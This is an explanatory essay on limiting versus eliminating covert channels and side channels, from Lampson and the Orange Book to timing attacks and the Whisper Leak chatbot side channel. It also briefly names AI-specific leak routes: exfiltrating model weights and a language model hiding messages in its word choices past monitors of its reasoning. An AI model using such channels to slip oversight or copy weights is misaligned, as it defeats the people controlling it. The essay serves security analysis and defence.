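# Limiting versus eliminating leaks and attack channels as security arguments for AI systems

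## What it means to limit a leak and what it means to remove it

In computer security, a channel is any path by which information can pass from one party to another. Some channels are intentional, such as a network connection. Others are side effects of how machines work. For example, a program that slows down the programs running alongside it reveals a little about what it is doing. A designer can eliminate an unwanted channel by building the system so that the path does not exist, or leave the path open and reduce how much information passes through it. Security engineers call the second approach bandwidth limiting, using "bandwidth" loosely to mean the number of bits a channel carries per unit of time.

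Companies that build AI systems both limit leaks and remove them, but often only limiting is practical. They can cap how much data leaves the computers holding a model, reword a model's text before anyone acts on it, or limit how many questions a user may ask. Each of these measures leaves a path open, so whether it protects anything depends on an argument about quantities. Researchers working on ordinary computers met most of the difficulties in that argument decades before chatbots.

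### The confinement problem

The usual starting point is Butler Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). It describes a customer who runs a program, the "service", that somebody else wrote. The customer has to give the service private data, such as income figures for a tax calculation, but does not trust the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass the data to anyone but the customer. A leak is in one respect worse than a wrong answer, because it generally leaves no sign that it happened, whereas a wrong answer gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

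Lampson then listed ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message, and an operating system can block these paths fairly easily. The bill is harder to block because the owner must receive a copy, and the service can encode data in the amounts. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but eliminating it takes much more work. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, while a second program watches the machine speed up and slow down. Other programs also affect the speed, which makes the signal noisy. A suitable code can still get the message through reliably, though at a lower rate, as long as the service has any effect on the machine's speed.

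Forbidding the service to call any other program would close all these paths, but Lampson dismissed the rule as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak. His note proposed "masking" instead. The customer fixes in advance what the bill will show and how the program will appear to load the machine, and the operating system enforces that pattern, if necessary by slowing the program down or making pointless disk accesses. Because the service cannot alter the pattern, the pattern carries no information from it. Enforcement may take a lot of resources, however, and avoiding this has been the attraction of limiting leaks from the beginning. For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson mentioned a "cheaper alternative", which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels, the highest rate at which they can carry information reliably. Two years later, Steven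 Lipner judged that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University, 2007).

### Covert channels, side channels and some terms from AI

Lampson reserved the name "covert channel" for paths that nobody meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. The term is now used more broadly. The *covert channel* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires "two cooperating entities" that transfer information against the system's security policy. Someone or something inside the system deliberately sends the information, and someone outside knows how to read it. A side channel is an unintended leak, such as the timing or size of messages, that an observer picks up even though nobody is trying to communicate with them. A covert sender can choose the most efficient code and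 repeat the message until it arrives, so a limit on a covert channel has to hold against the sender's best effort.

Chatbots provide a recent example of a side channel. The language models behind them produce text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). The model computes one token at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Most chatbot services send the text to the user piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the sizes of the packets or the time between them.

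McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed on 28 language models that these traces can reveal what a conversation is about. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated questions. The secret at stake is a single bit, whether someone asked about that topic. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), projects the results onto an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 conversations, one of them on the topic. For many of the models, the eavesdropper could catch 5 to 50 per cent of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms. This projection is extrapolated from test data, and real traffic may differ.

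The remedies include both approaches. OpenAI and Microsoft limited the leak by adding random text of varying length to the pieces of each response, which makes the channel harder to read but leaves it open. Microsoft judged that this brought the attack on its own service below the level of a practical risk. The company also suggested that worried users choose services that do not stream their answers, which removes the leak because there is no sequence of packets to analyse.

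Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, and a large model's weights fill a very large file. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data, such as weights, out of a protected system. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these reasoning systems. People or other programs can check the written reasoning for signs of a problem.

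Steganography is hiding a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes the standard example of overwriting the two least significant bits of every pixel in a picture, a change that no viewer would notice. A picture of a million pixels can hide two million bits this way. A language model could similarly hide a message in its choices between equally good words. In steganography, the sender has permission to communicate, just as Lampson's service has permission to issue a bill, and hides the unauthorized message inside the permitted one.

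### The argument from elimination

The conclusion of an elimination argument is that nothing passes from one party to another, whatever the sender does. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave this idea an exact form under the name noninterference. They treated a system as a machine that receives commands from its users one after another and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands *w*, and strike out every command that came from a group of users *G*. Call what remains *w′*. The group *G* does not interfere with another user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

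output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *w′*.

If the equation holds, then whatever *G* does, *u* sees exactly what *u* would have seen if *G* had done nothing, so *G* cannot send *u* even one bit.

The equation does not depend on the amount of data, the length of time, or the attacker's patience or skill, and it does not require anyone to catch the attacker. Because the amount of data doesn't matter, a one-bit secret is as safe as a large collection of data.

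### The argument from limiting

In a limiting argument, if at most *R* bits can pass per second and the harm requires *S* bits, then the harm takes at least *S*/*R* seconds.

The arithmetic is sound, but it establishes only a delay. The defender can conclude that the harm will not happen only if *S* is known and large compared with *R*, and the leak ends before *S*/*R* seconds have passed because somebody detects it, the secret expires, or the channel closes permanently after a fixed amount has leaked.

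Suppose a channel is limited to 1,000 bits per second. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking it would take about 253 years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key, a common length, would take about a quarter of a second. The limit is therefore a strong defence for the file but doesn't protect the key.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
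| One-terabyte file | 8 trillion | about 253 years | over 250,000 years |
| Page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 24 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Encryption key | 256 | about a quarter of a second | just over 4 minutes |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | a thousandth of a second | 1 second |

Slowing the channel a thousandfold does not keep the key secret. Millen made the same complaint about official guidance that graded covert channels by their speed, and asked how long a 512-bit key would stay secret at one bit per second. The whole key would leak in under nine minutes. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking in full for a year by slowing the channel alone, a defender would have to limit it to one bit every 34 hours.

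*S* is harder to determine than the size of a file, because it is the smallest number of bits that lets the attacker do the damage. The attacker may be able to compress the file, or may want only part of it. Part of a key can also be enough. *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, a survey by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs of cryptography that tolerates leaks, uses a lemma stating that if an attacker learns ℓ bits about a secret, the secret's unpredictability, also measured in bits, falls by at most ℓ. An attacker who has 200 bits of a random 256-bit key faces 56 bits of uncertainty, or 2^56 possible keys, which powerful computers can try one by one. For practical purposes, *S* is therefore nearer 200 than 256.

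Sometimes the defender can choose *S*. Alwen and colleagues assume that nobody can completely eliminate side channels and malicious software. One response they survey is to deliberately make the secret key so large that a virus could not send it all out before someone found the virus, and to design the cryptography so that honest users read only a small part of the key each time. This is a limiting argument with explicit premises. Its weak point is the estimate of how much a virus can send, which depends on the cost and speed of networks and on how quickly people find intruders.

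The premise that something will end the leak needs evidence. Lampson observed that leaks tend to leave no trace, and a slow leak gives a monitor less to notice than a fast one, so detection cannot be assumed. Expiry of the secret is more dependable where it applies. If the owner replaces a 256-bit key every hour, a channel slower than one bit every 14 seconds cannot deliver the whole key before it is replaced. But the old key must then be worthless, and it isn't if it still opens messages that an eavesdropper recorded earlier. Some secrets, such as a medical history, hardly expire at all.

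### Rate caps and total caps

A rate cap of *R* bits per second lets up to *R* × *t* bits leak in *t* seconds, so the possible leak grows for as long as the channel stays open. A total cap limits how much can ever leak, and the channel closes when that limit is reached. If the limit is less than *S*, the harm does not happen, and the defender needs neither detection nor a deadline.

If a channel leaks 1,000 bits per second about the same 256-bit key but shuts permanently after 100 bits, the attacker gets those 100 bits within a tenth of a second and never gets more. By the lemma in Alwen and colleagues, at least 156 bits of uncertainty remain, far too many for a brute-force search. Very small leaks are safer still, because an attacker with no channel could guess the leaked bits. A guess at ℓ bits is right once in 2^ℓ tries, so a ten-bit leak multiplies an attacker's chance of success by at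 most 1,024. That increase matters a great deal if the whole secret is only ten bits long.

Total caps are rarer than rate caps because the count can never reset, and when the allowance runs out, the service has to stop or the owner has to replace the secret. Many limits that look like total caps do reset. If each bill can hide 20 bits, thirteen bills can hold a 256-bit key. A cap per day, per account or per conversation is also only a rate cap against anyone who can come back the next day, open another account or start another conversation. A rate cap becomes a total cap when a deadline is certain. For example, 1,000 bits per second for one hour is 3.6 million bits, which is a negligible part of a terabyte but enough for 14,000 256-bit keys.

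### Paths that the model leaves out

Elimination avoids these calculations, but it relies on a proof about a mathematical description of the system, and information can escape along any path that the description omits. Goguen and Meseguer's equation, for example, covers the outputs that the system gives its users. They noted that users may learn things in other ways, which they did not attempt to describe.

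Millen ran into this difficulty early on at the research organisation MITRE, just after proving mathematically that an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine, satisfied the standard security model of the day. At a meeting, the kernel's designer explained how a program with access to secrets could signal to one without it by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covered only who may read and write which data, not whether the disk was full.

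Later proofs cover far more but still exclude some channels. The small kernel seL4 has a computer-checked proof that secrets do not leak. Its published list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, says the result holds only for channels visible in the model, which in practice means all storage channels inside the kernel and no timing channels. A storage channel works through something that one program changes and another reads, and a timing channel works through how long things take. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on closing timing channels in operating systems, makes the same distinction. It accepts that designers can in principle eliminate storage channels completely, but says the formal methods of its day could not prove that a non-trivial system has no timing channels.

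Limiting arguments also have this problem, because *R* has to cover all channels combined, including those nobody has listed. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The current US control, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, calls for a search for covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth, but the estimate can include only the channels that the search finds. The harm from missing a channel depends on the size of the secret. If a defender overlooks a second channel of 1,000 bits per second, the terabyte file takes about 127 years to leak instead of 253, and the defence still works. If a proof of elimination meant to protect an encryption key overlooks the same channel, the key leaks in a quarter of a second.

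## Covert channels in military computers: how they were measured, tolerated and removed

Limits on leak rates were tried longest on computers that the US military wanted people with different clearances to share. Such a machine, called a multilevel system, might hold both secret and unclassified data. Programs at the secret level may read unclassified data, and unclassified programs may send data to the secret level, but no data may flow from the secret level to the unclassified one.

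The main threat to this rule is a Trojan horse, a program that does hidden work alongside its apparent job. If a user with a secret clearance unknowingly runs one, it can read secret files. To leak them, it then needs only a way to signal to a partner program at the unclassified level. The literature calls the sender High and the receiver Low. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers and officials argued over whether a system should let High signal to Low at all and, if so, how fast.

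### Capacity and noise

The measuring rests on information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, applied it to this problem at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Let *X* be the symbol that High sends and *Y* the symbol that Low receives. The entropy of *X*,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

measures in bits how uncertain Low is about the symbol beforehand. If High sends 0 and 1 equally often, H(X) is one bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after Low has seen *Y*. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that gets across:

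I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

High cannot change the noise but can choose how often to send each symbol. The capacity is the highest mutual information that any such choice achieves:

C = max I(X;Y), in bits per use of the channel.

Calculating the capacity in bits per second means maximising the ratio of I(X;Y) to the average time per symbol, because High may achieve a higher rate by favouring the quick symbols. A defender can therefore lower the capacity by slowing the symbols or adding noise.

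Suppose Low reads each bit correctly three times in four. About 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain after each use, so the capacity is about 0.19 bits per use. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. High can therefore send a long message almost perfectly at a little over five uses per bit. Without such a code, High can repeat each bit and let Low take a majority vote, which is slower but also works. Noise stops the leak only if it makes *Y* independent of *X*, so that H(X|Y) equals H(X).

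Moskowitz and Kang used a database to show how noise harms users who are not leaking anything. The database keeps copies of low data at higher levels. Any holder of a copy can cancel a low user's update by voting to abort, and a trusted program hides how each holder voted. High sends a 1 by voting to abort, which always works. To send a 0, High votes for the update, but Low sees a 0 only if nobody else aborts. If *n* other users each abort with probability *p*, a 0 arrives intact with probability (1 − p)^n.

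The system could raise *p* on purpose to jam the channel. But when no Trojan horse is present, all *n* + 2 users abort at that rate, and an honest update takes 1/(1 − p)^(n+2) attempts on average. For thirteen other users, the formulas give these values:

| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity of the leak, bits per attempt | Average attempts for one honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
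| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |
| 35% | 0.002 | 640 |

The noise slows legitimate work about as much as it slows the leak. Even in the last row, where the database is close to unusable, High can still send one bit in about 500 attempts. *Mitigating Covert Channels*, a set of UC Davis course slides, says that heavy noise of this kind does not close the channel "but makes it useless", though whether it is useless depends on how much High has to send.

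### A zero-capacity channel that leaks

Capacity describes a channel's long-run behavior. Shannon defined the capacity of a noiseless channel as the limit of log₂(*N*)/*t* as *t* grows without bound, where *N* is the number of different messages that High could send in exactly *t* units of time. Moskowitz and Kang built an example to show how little capacity reveals about short messages.

In their channel, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two, the third four, and the *n*th takes 2^(n−1). Sending *n* bits takes

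1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks.

Sending *n* bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2^n − 1) bits per tick. This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the capacity is exactly zero. But every bit arrives without error, and the first four take only 15 ticks.

If a tick lasts a millisecond, High can send twenty bits, enough for a six-digit code, in about seventeen and a half minutes. Thirty bits take twelve days, and a 64-bit key would take more than 500 million years. The channel can therefore leak the code but not the key in a practical amount of time, even though its capacity is zero in both cases.

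Moskowitz and Kang also described a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterward. Its capacity is zero too, because a fixed number of bits averages to zero over unlimited time. The same is true of any channel with a cap on the total bits it can carry, whether the cap is ten bits or ten billion.

They therefore proposed that a security analysis should also apply a "small message criterion", which states how much short leakage the system's owners will tolerate. It has three parts:

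- the length of the message in bits
- the time it takes to leak
- the fidelity with which it arrives

Fidelity matters because a damaged message can still do harm. For example, an answer to a yes-or-no question that is right three times in four may be good enough to act on. Owners could set a stricter criterion for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang did not propose any values or apply the criterion to their own database example. An analyst can use the criterion to decide which questions to ask, but someone who knows the secrets has to answer them.

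The two also objected to calling capacity "bandwidth", as most of the security literature did. For a communications engineer, bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a signal occupies, measured in hertz. Shannon's formula for a line with random background noise is

C = W log₂(1 + P/N),

where *W* is the bandwidth, *P* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. A line of 3,000 hertz can carry 3,000 bits per second if signal and noise are equally strong, and about 30,000 if the signal is a thousand times stronger. The bandwidth is the same in both cases, so it cannot be another name for the capacity. The loose usage survived anyway.

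### The Orange Book

Official policy came from the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard, slightly changed, in 1985. It is better known as the Orange Book. Evaluators used it to place systems in classes, with A1 at the top. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, went through the classes one by one:

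| Class | What the developer had to do about covert channels |
|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Nothing, because these systems always run at a single level |
| B1 | Nothing, although such systems probably have plenty of them |
| B2 | Search for storage channels, estimate their maximum rates, and make it possible to audit their use |
| B3 | Extend the search and the estimates to timing channels |
| A1 | As for B3, but using formal methods in the search |

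According to Proctor and Neumann, designs of class B2 and above had to avoid storage channels faster than one bit per second and be able to audit those faster than a tenth of a bit per second. The same limits applied to timing channels from class B3. Auditing here means logging the events by which someone could use a channel, so that an administrator can find them later.

The Orange Book required searching for covert channels, measuring them and being able to audit them, but it offered its speed limits only as advice. The limits appear in a closing chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which describes channels below one bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". It says that removing every faster channel may be impractical, and it asks for the ability to audit channels above a tenth of a bit per second "wherever possible".

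The chapter also calls any rate above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Its argument is that it would be odd to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as an ordinary device printed it. This argument does not show that a slower channel is safe.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written mainly by Virgil Gligor and published by the National Computer Security Center in 1993, acknowledges that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". They rest on a judgement that slower channels are usually acceptable and that closing them would reduce performance. Gligor argued that nobody can set sensible limits while designing or evaluating a system, because the right limit depends on what information the system will hold.

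One system processes up to 10,000 satellite pictures of farm crops, each of about two million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one picture in about 200 seconds. In an hour it would leak at most 18 pictures, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and an audit would very probably detect a channel that ran for that long. Gligor concluded that 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, could be acceptable in this system. That conclusion holds only if the attacker wants pictures in bulk, because one particular picture could be leaked in under four minutes.

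The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than eleven minutes. The Orange Book did not call for auditing channels that slow. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking the whole key would take at least eight hours.

Even that limit is too high, because an attacker may need only part of the key. In eight hours, such a channel can leak about 57 of the 64 bits, which leaves roughly a hundred keys to try. After seven hours, about 12,000 remain, which a computer can also try immediately. To leave 40 bits unknown at the end of the session, which is still not many, the limit would have to be below 0.0009 bits per second.

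The limits also applied to each channel separately. Gligor's guide describes how a sender can use several channels together, either in turn, which saves time on coordination, or in parallel on a machine with several processors. A simple estimate of the parallel rate is the sum of the individual rates. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable under the Orange Book, but together they could carry 18 bits per second, enough to leak a 64-bit key in under four seconds. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended that developers consider this combined use, although the guide did.

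### Measuring the channels and slowing them down

One worked example of measurement in the guide is Secure Xenix, a version of the UNIX operating system for multilevel use. One of its channels used the system's table of files. High either fills the table or leaves room in it, and Low then tries to open a file, which fails if the table is full. Another channel used the UNIX rule that nobody can delete a directory with files in it. Low tries to delete a directory that belongs to the high level, and the outcome reveals whether High has put a file there.

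To find a channel's capacity, the analyst timed every system call that the sender and receiver needed. On an IBM PS/2, a bit sent through the file table took 18 to 30 milliseconds, depending on its value and the bit before it. The analyst then wrote equations for the number of different messages that fit into a given time, and the growth rate of that number gave the capacity. The analyst favoured the attacker by assuming no noise, no other programs running, and no time lost in coordinating sender and receiver. Other programs could cut the real rate by up to about 75 per cent, but a defender could not rely on them to be running.

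The calculated rate for the file table channel was 47.63 bits per second, far above the recommended limit. For the directory channel, the guide gives 0.512 bits per second, which cannot be the maximum because a cruder calculation on the next pages, which assumes a simple code, gives 0.572. The guide's solution to its own equation corresponds to about 0.74. The error doesn't move the channel across either official threshold, but the guide was supposed to teach developers how to do this calculation.

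Millen, who had devised the method and contributed to the guide, was sceptical of the whole exercise in 1999. He joked that the misuse of "bandwidth" hinted at how rigorous the measuring was. He wrote that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", which officials kept expanding and revising. The benchmark of 100 bits per second came from an earlier generation of teleprinters. Researchers had since found channels that carried thousands of bits per second in hardware that programs share, such as the connection between processor and memory, and these channels were nearly unavoidable.

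Finding covert channels was no more exact than measuring them. Millen recalled that the automated tools reported nonexistent channels and needed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing, so developers used the tools only a few times. A more popular method could be done with little more than a list of the system's commands, though nobody recommended doing it with so little.

Still, some remedies worked well with little disruption. Many systems numbered new processes in order, so High could signal by starting a process or not, and Low could look for a gap in the numbers. This channel could carry from 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random could reduce that to almost nothing, with almost no drawback. For channels that work by exhausting a resource, like the file table, the guide suggests a delay before the error message. Ordinary programs rarely run out of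 the resource, so they rarely wait, while High and Low need the error for every 1 they send. Both remedies cause little disruption because they affect something that the leak needs and ordinary work does not, whereas adding aborts to the database did the opposite.

Auditing was a weaker defence than the Orange Book suggested. The standard required only that a system be *able* to audit storage channels, and administrators could leave the auditing switched off. Gligor wrote that even with auditing on, an auditor often cannot tell from the logs whether system calls are being used to leak data or for ordinary work, or which program is the sender. The auditor also cannot recover what leaked if the sender encrypted it first. For some timing channels, auditing is impractical. These are serious gaps if a slow channel is supposed to be safe because someone will notice it in time.

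### The case for removing every channel

Proctor and Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, rejected the official tolerance of slow channels. They argued that delays and noise only make malicious users wait longer for their answers than legitimate users do.

They gave two examples in which compromise is, in their words, "postponed but not prevented". In the first, a very noisy channel appears to carry one bit per second but delivers only a millionth of that in usable information. An attacker can still learn the answer to a secret yes-or-no question in just under twelve days. In the second, the channel carries one bit every thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes, and each bit has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. The attacker asks for the same answer repeatedly and accepts the more frequent result. After nineteen answers, which take a little over five hours, the majority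 is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The five-hour channel is 1,000 times slower than the rate that the Orange Book accepted, and a hundred times slower than the rate at which it asked for auditing. The example also shows why capacity is a poor guide to short messages. The channel's capacity implies about an hour and a half per bit, but that figure holds only for long messages with good codes. Sending a single bit with 99 per cent confidence takes more than three times as long. Capacity therefore overstates the danger of this channel, but gives no indication of the danger of Moskowitz and Kang's zero-capacity channel.

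Proctor and Neumann did accept slow channels in some situations. A slow channel does no harm if all the secrets are short-lived, such as tactical information that will be public by the time it has leaked. But if a single yes-or-no answer is enough to do the damage, slow channels are acceptable only if that answer needs to stay secret for just a split second or every channel is extremely slow. A slow channel is also tolerable if exploiting it would cost more than the data is worth, though they thought that putting a price on national security data was "foolish and perhaps illegal". Channels of any speed are harmless if every user is cleared to see everything, and most are harmless if experts have checked every program for Trojan horses, a check that few installations could afford.

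Most multilevel installations fit none of these cases, so Proctor and Neumann looked for a design without covert channels. They traced most of the channels to one habit of operating systems, which is to share resources according to current demand. This is what lets High signal through the load on the processor, as in Lampson's example. Three other ways of sharing do not carry this signal:

- **Static allocation** gives each level a fixed share, which lies idle when that level has no use for it.
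- **Delayed allocation** lets High borrow what Low isn't using. Low must get it back exactly as fast as it would get a free resource, so the system has to slow down the handing out of free resources to match.
- **Manual allocation** changes the shares only when a person does something, such as logging in, through a path that no Trojan horse can imitate.

All three waste capacity, though static allocation usually wastes the most. A general-purpose processor shares many resources, including memory, the connections to it, and the operating system's internal tables. Proctor and Neumann doubted that anyone could share all of them safely in a practical machine, and noted that no designer had come close to doing so.

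They proposed giving each level its own processors, which had become affordable as prices fell. High could still read low data, through special disk drives that store several levels' data and serve each level on a timetable that High cannot influence. Network hardware would give each level its own fixed band of frequencies. An organisation with hundreds of levels but only a few kinds of clearance could use one processor for all the levels that the same people are cleared to see. Covert channels inside that processor would not matter, because anyone who received data through them would already be cleared to see it.

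The design gives up some functions. People would have to help move data down to a lower level and keep data consistent between levels. Programs at a low level could not get automatic confirmation that data they sent up had arrived. Proctor and Neumann thought that many applications, perhaps most, needed none of these functions. They admitted that nobody had yet tried to build the disk drives.

### Acknowledgements and the pump

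Two years later, Moskowitz and Kang argued the opposite, that many practical systems can never be completely free of covert channels, mainly because reliable communication needs acknowledgements. A program that sends a message has to learn whether it arrived to know whether to resend it. When Low sends data up to High, High sends an acknowledgement back down, and it can signal to Low by choosing when to send it.

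They illustrated the problem with a payroll system. The hours an employee has worked are low data, and pay details are high data. Each week the system calculates the pay from the hours and then resets the hours to zero. On an ordinary computer, the reset waits for confirmation that the calculation is finished. On a multilevel system, the timing of that confirmation is a covert channel.

Other researchers had proposed a version with no such channel. A filter answers the low program immediately, regardless of what the high program does, and the system keeps old versions of the hours so that the high program can read the right one later. Moskowitz and Kang accepted that this closed the channel but pointed out two ways an employee could be paid incorrectly. If the message never reaches the payroll program, the low program does not find out and resets the hours anyway. Storage is also finite,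 so the system must eventually delete old versions, possibly before the high program has read them.

Proctor and Neumann agreed with Moskowitz and Kang that a practical multilevel system apparently cannot offer reliable writing up, meaning confirmed delivery from Low to High, without covert channels. They disagreed about how many applications need it, though neither pair offered a count. Proctor and Neumann considered it a luxury for most users, while Moskowitz and Kang considered reliability an integral part of any secure database.

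If the acknowledgement has to stay, the remaining option is to make it carry less information. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, had already designed a device for this purpose. The pump sits between Low and High. When Low sends a message, the pump stores it in a buffer and sends Low an acknowledgement. Separately, the pump delivers the message to High and deletes it once High has acknowledged it. High never answers Low directly. Messages are numbered so that a crash does not lose or duplicate any.

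The buffer alone does not close the channel. High can stop accepting messages until Low has filled the buffer. From then on, the pump can acknowledge a new message only when High removes an old one, so High controls exactly how long Low waits. Suppose the shortest possible wait is *T*, and High uses a wait of *T* for 0 and 2*T* for 1. The number of different messages that fit into a given time then grows like the Fibonacci numbers, and the capacity is

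(1/T) × log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/T.

High can raise the capacity towards 1/*T* by using more than two different wait times. If *T* is 10 milliseconds, the capacity is between 69 and 100 bits per second.

One remedy is to cap the number of acknowledgements per second, but that slows down honest users all the time. The pump instead adds a random delay to each acknowledgement and bases the delays on High's recent average response time. Low then receives acknowledgements at about the rate that High accepts messages. This costs an honest sender almost no throughput, because sending faster would only fill the buffer. A Trojan horse on the high side can no longer control most of the timing that Low observes, because a single early or late response barely changes the average, and the random delay hides the change.

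The UC Davis slides give the reduced capacity as about 1/(nr), where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds and *r* is the time an acknowledgement takes when there is room. With a 100-message buffer and an *r* of 10 milliseconds, the capacity falls from as much as 100 bits per second to about one. This brings the channel down to the Orange Book's recommended limit with few drawbacks, but a 64-bit key still leaks in about a minute at that rate.

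The slides also describe a setting that closes the channel. If the pump always delays acknowledgements for longer than High takes to receive a message, the buffer never fills and High has no control over the timing. But Low then often has to wait even when the buffer has room. The pump can therefore run with either no leak or no unnecessary delay, and its designers aimed for a compromise between the two.

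Moskowitz and Kang said that the pump also does well on their small message criterion, since it makes even a tiny message hard to send quickly. Because of the averaging, High has to change its pace over many messages before Low can notice anything. But a patient sender can still send one bit by changing its pace for an hour.

Of the two designs, only the pump was built. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) traces its history over more than ten years at the Naval Research Laboratory, including difficulties with manufacturing and certification. Millen suspected that Proctor and Neumann's system was never built because no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done". The most serious proposal for a system without covert channels was therefore never used to test the claim that a practical system must have them.

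To use these channels outside a laboratory, an attacker would have to plant a Trojan horse, have it find the right data, and leak the data slowly to a second program without setting off an alarm. Millen wrote that the question of whether anyone had done this went unanswered for years because it was so sensitive. Then, at a workshop, someone asked Bob Morris whether a malicious party had ever really tried, and he answered "Yes." Millen reported no details, so we can't tell from his account how often it happened or how fast the channels were.

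## Timing leaks: added noise, coarser clocks and constant-time code

Unlike a covert channel on a military computer, a timing side channel doesn't need a Trojan horse to send the data. An ordinary program takes slightly longer to handle some secrets than others, and anyone who can time it often enough may be able to work out the secret. Defenders have tried to make the timing measurements less precise and to write programs whose running time does not depend on the secret.

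### How running time reveals a key

Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed how to recover an entire secret key from running times. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used kinds of cryptography, both rely on calculating

y^x mod n,

which means raising *y* to the power *x* and keeping the remainder after dividing by *n*. Here *x* is the secret key, and *y* is a message that an eavesdropper can see.

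A simple program for this works through the bits of *x* one at a time. At each bit it squares an intermediate result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by *y*. The multiplication takes slightly longer for some messages than for others. An attacker who knows the earlier bits can predict which messages would make this multiplication slow. If the total times match the prediction, the bit is probably 1. The attacker then reuses the same measurements for the next bit. After a wrong guess, the predictions stop matching the measured times, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

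Kocher timed 5,000 such operations, with 256-bit keys, on a 120-megahertz PC. They took about 0.42 seconds each and typically varied by 235 microseconds, or less than 0.06 per cent. From this variation, using 250 measurements at a time, Kocher could tell right from wrong guesses about pairs of key bits in 88.5 per cent of 2,450 trials.

Kocher's timing attack recovers the whole key because each new message gives a different measurement of the same secret. An attacker would learn much less if running time revealed only a general fact about the key, such as how many of its bits are 1. For the 56-bit keys of DES, an older cipher, Kocher calculated that this count reveals about four bits of information on average.

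Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, recovered a 1,024-bit RSA key from a web server that used OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypting web traffic. The server was about half a mile away, with three routers in between. A typical attack took about 1.4 million queries and two hours, and relied on a timing difference of about 0.05 per cent. At the time, many engineers still thought that web servers were safe because a busy server's other work would mask the differences.

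To break the 1,024-bit key, the attack had to extract only 256 bits, at 5,600 queries per bit. The security of an RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, here of 512 bits each, and a known mathematical method finds both from the first half of either. A defender who estimated the necessary leak from the length of the key would have overestimated it fourfold.

### Why random delay only raises the cost

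An obvious response is to add a random delay to every answer. Suppose that the secret changes the average running time by *d*, and that the random part of each measurement has a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ. If the delays are independent, the average of *n* measurements has a standard deviation of only

σ/√n.

An attacker who averages n measurements can detect a timing difference *d* once σ/√n is well below *d*, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number of measurements needed therefore grows with (σ/d)², so ten times the noise requires a hundred times as many measurements. Adding noise doesn't change *d*, and enough measurements will reveal it however much noise is added.

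In Kocher's example, a system's running time varies by 10 milliseconds, and an attacker can break it with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number to about ten million. Kocher thought most attackers couldn't gather that many, but still considered the margin inadequate for a cryptographic system. The delay would also have to average several seconds, and honest users would face it on every request. If the average were three seconds, an attacker making one request at a time would need nearly a year, but one who could run a hundred at once would need three and a half days. By comparison, making a key ten bits longer multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 1,024 and adds almost no work for honest users.

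An attacker can also remove noise that nobody added on purpose. Brumley and Boneh repeated each query seven times and took the median to remove noise from the network and other programs.

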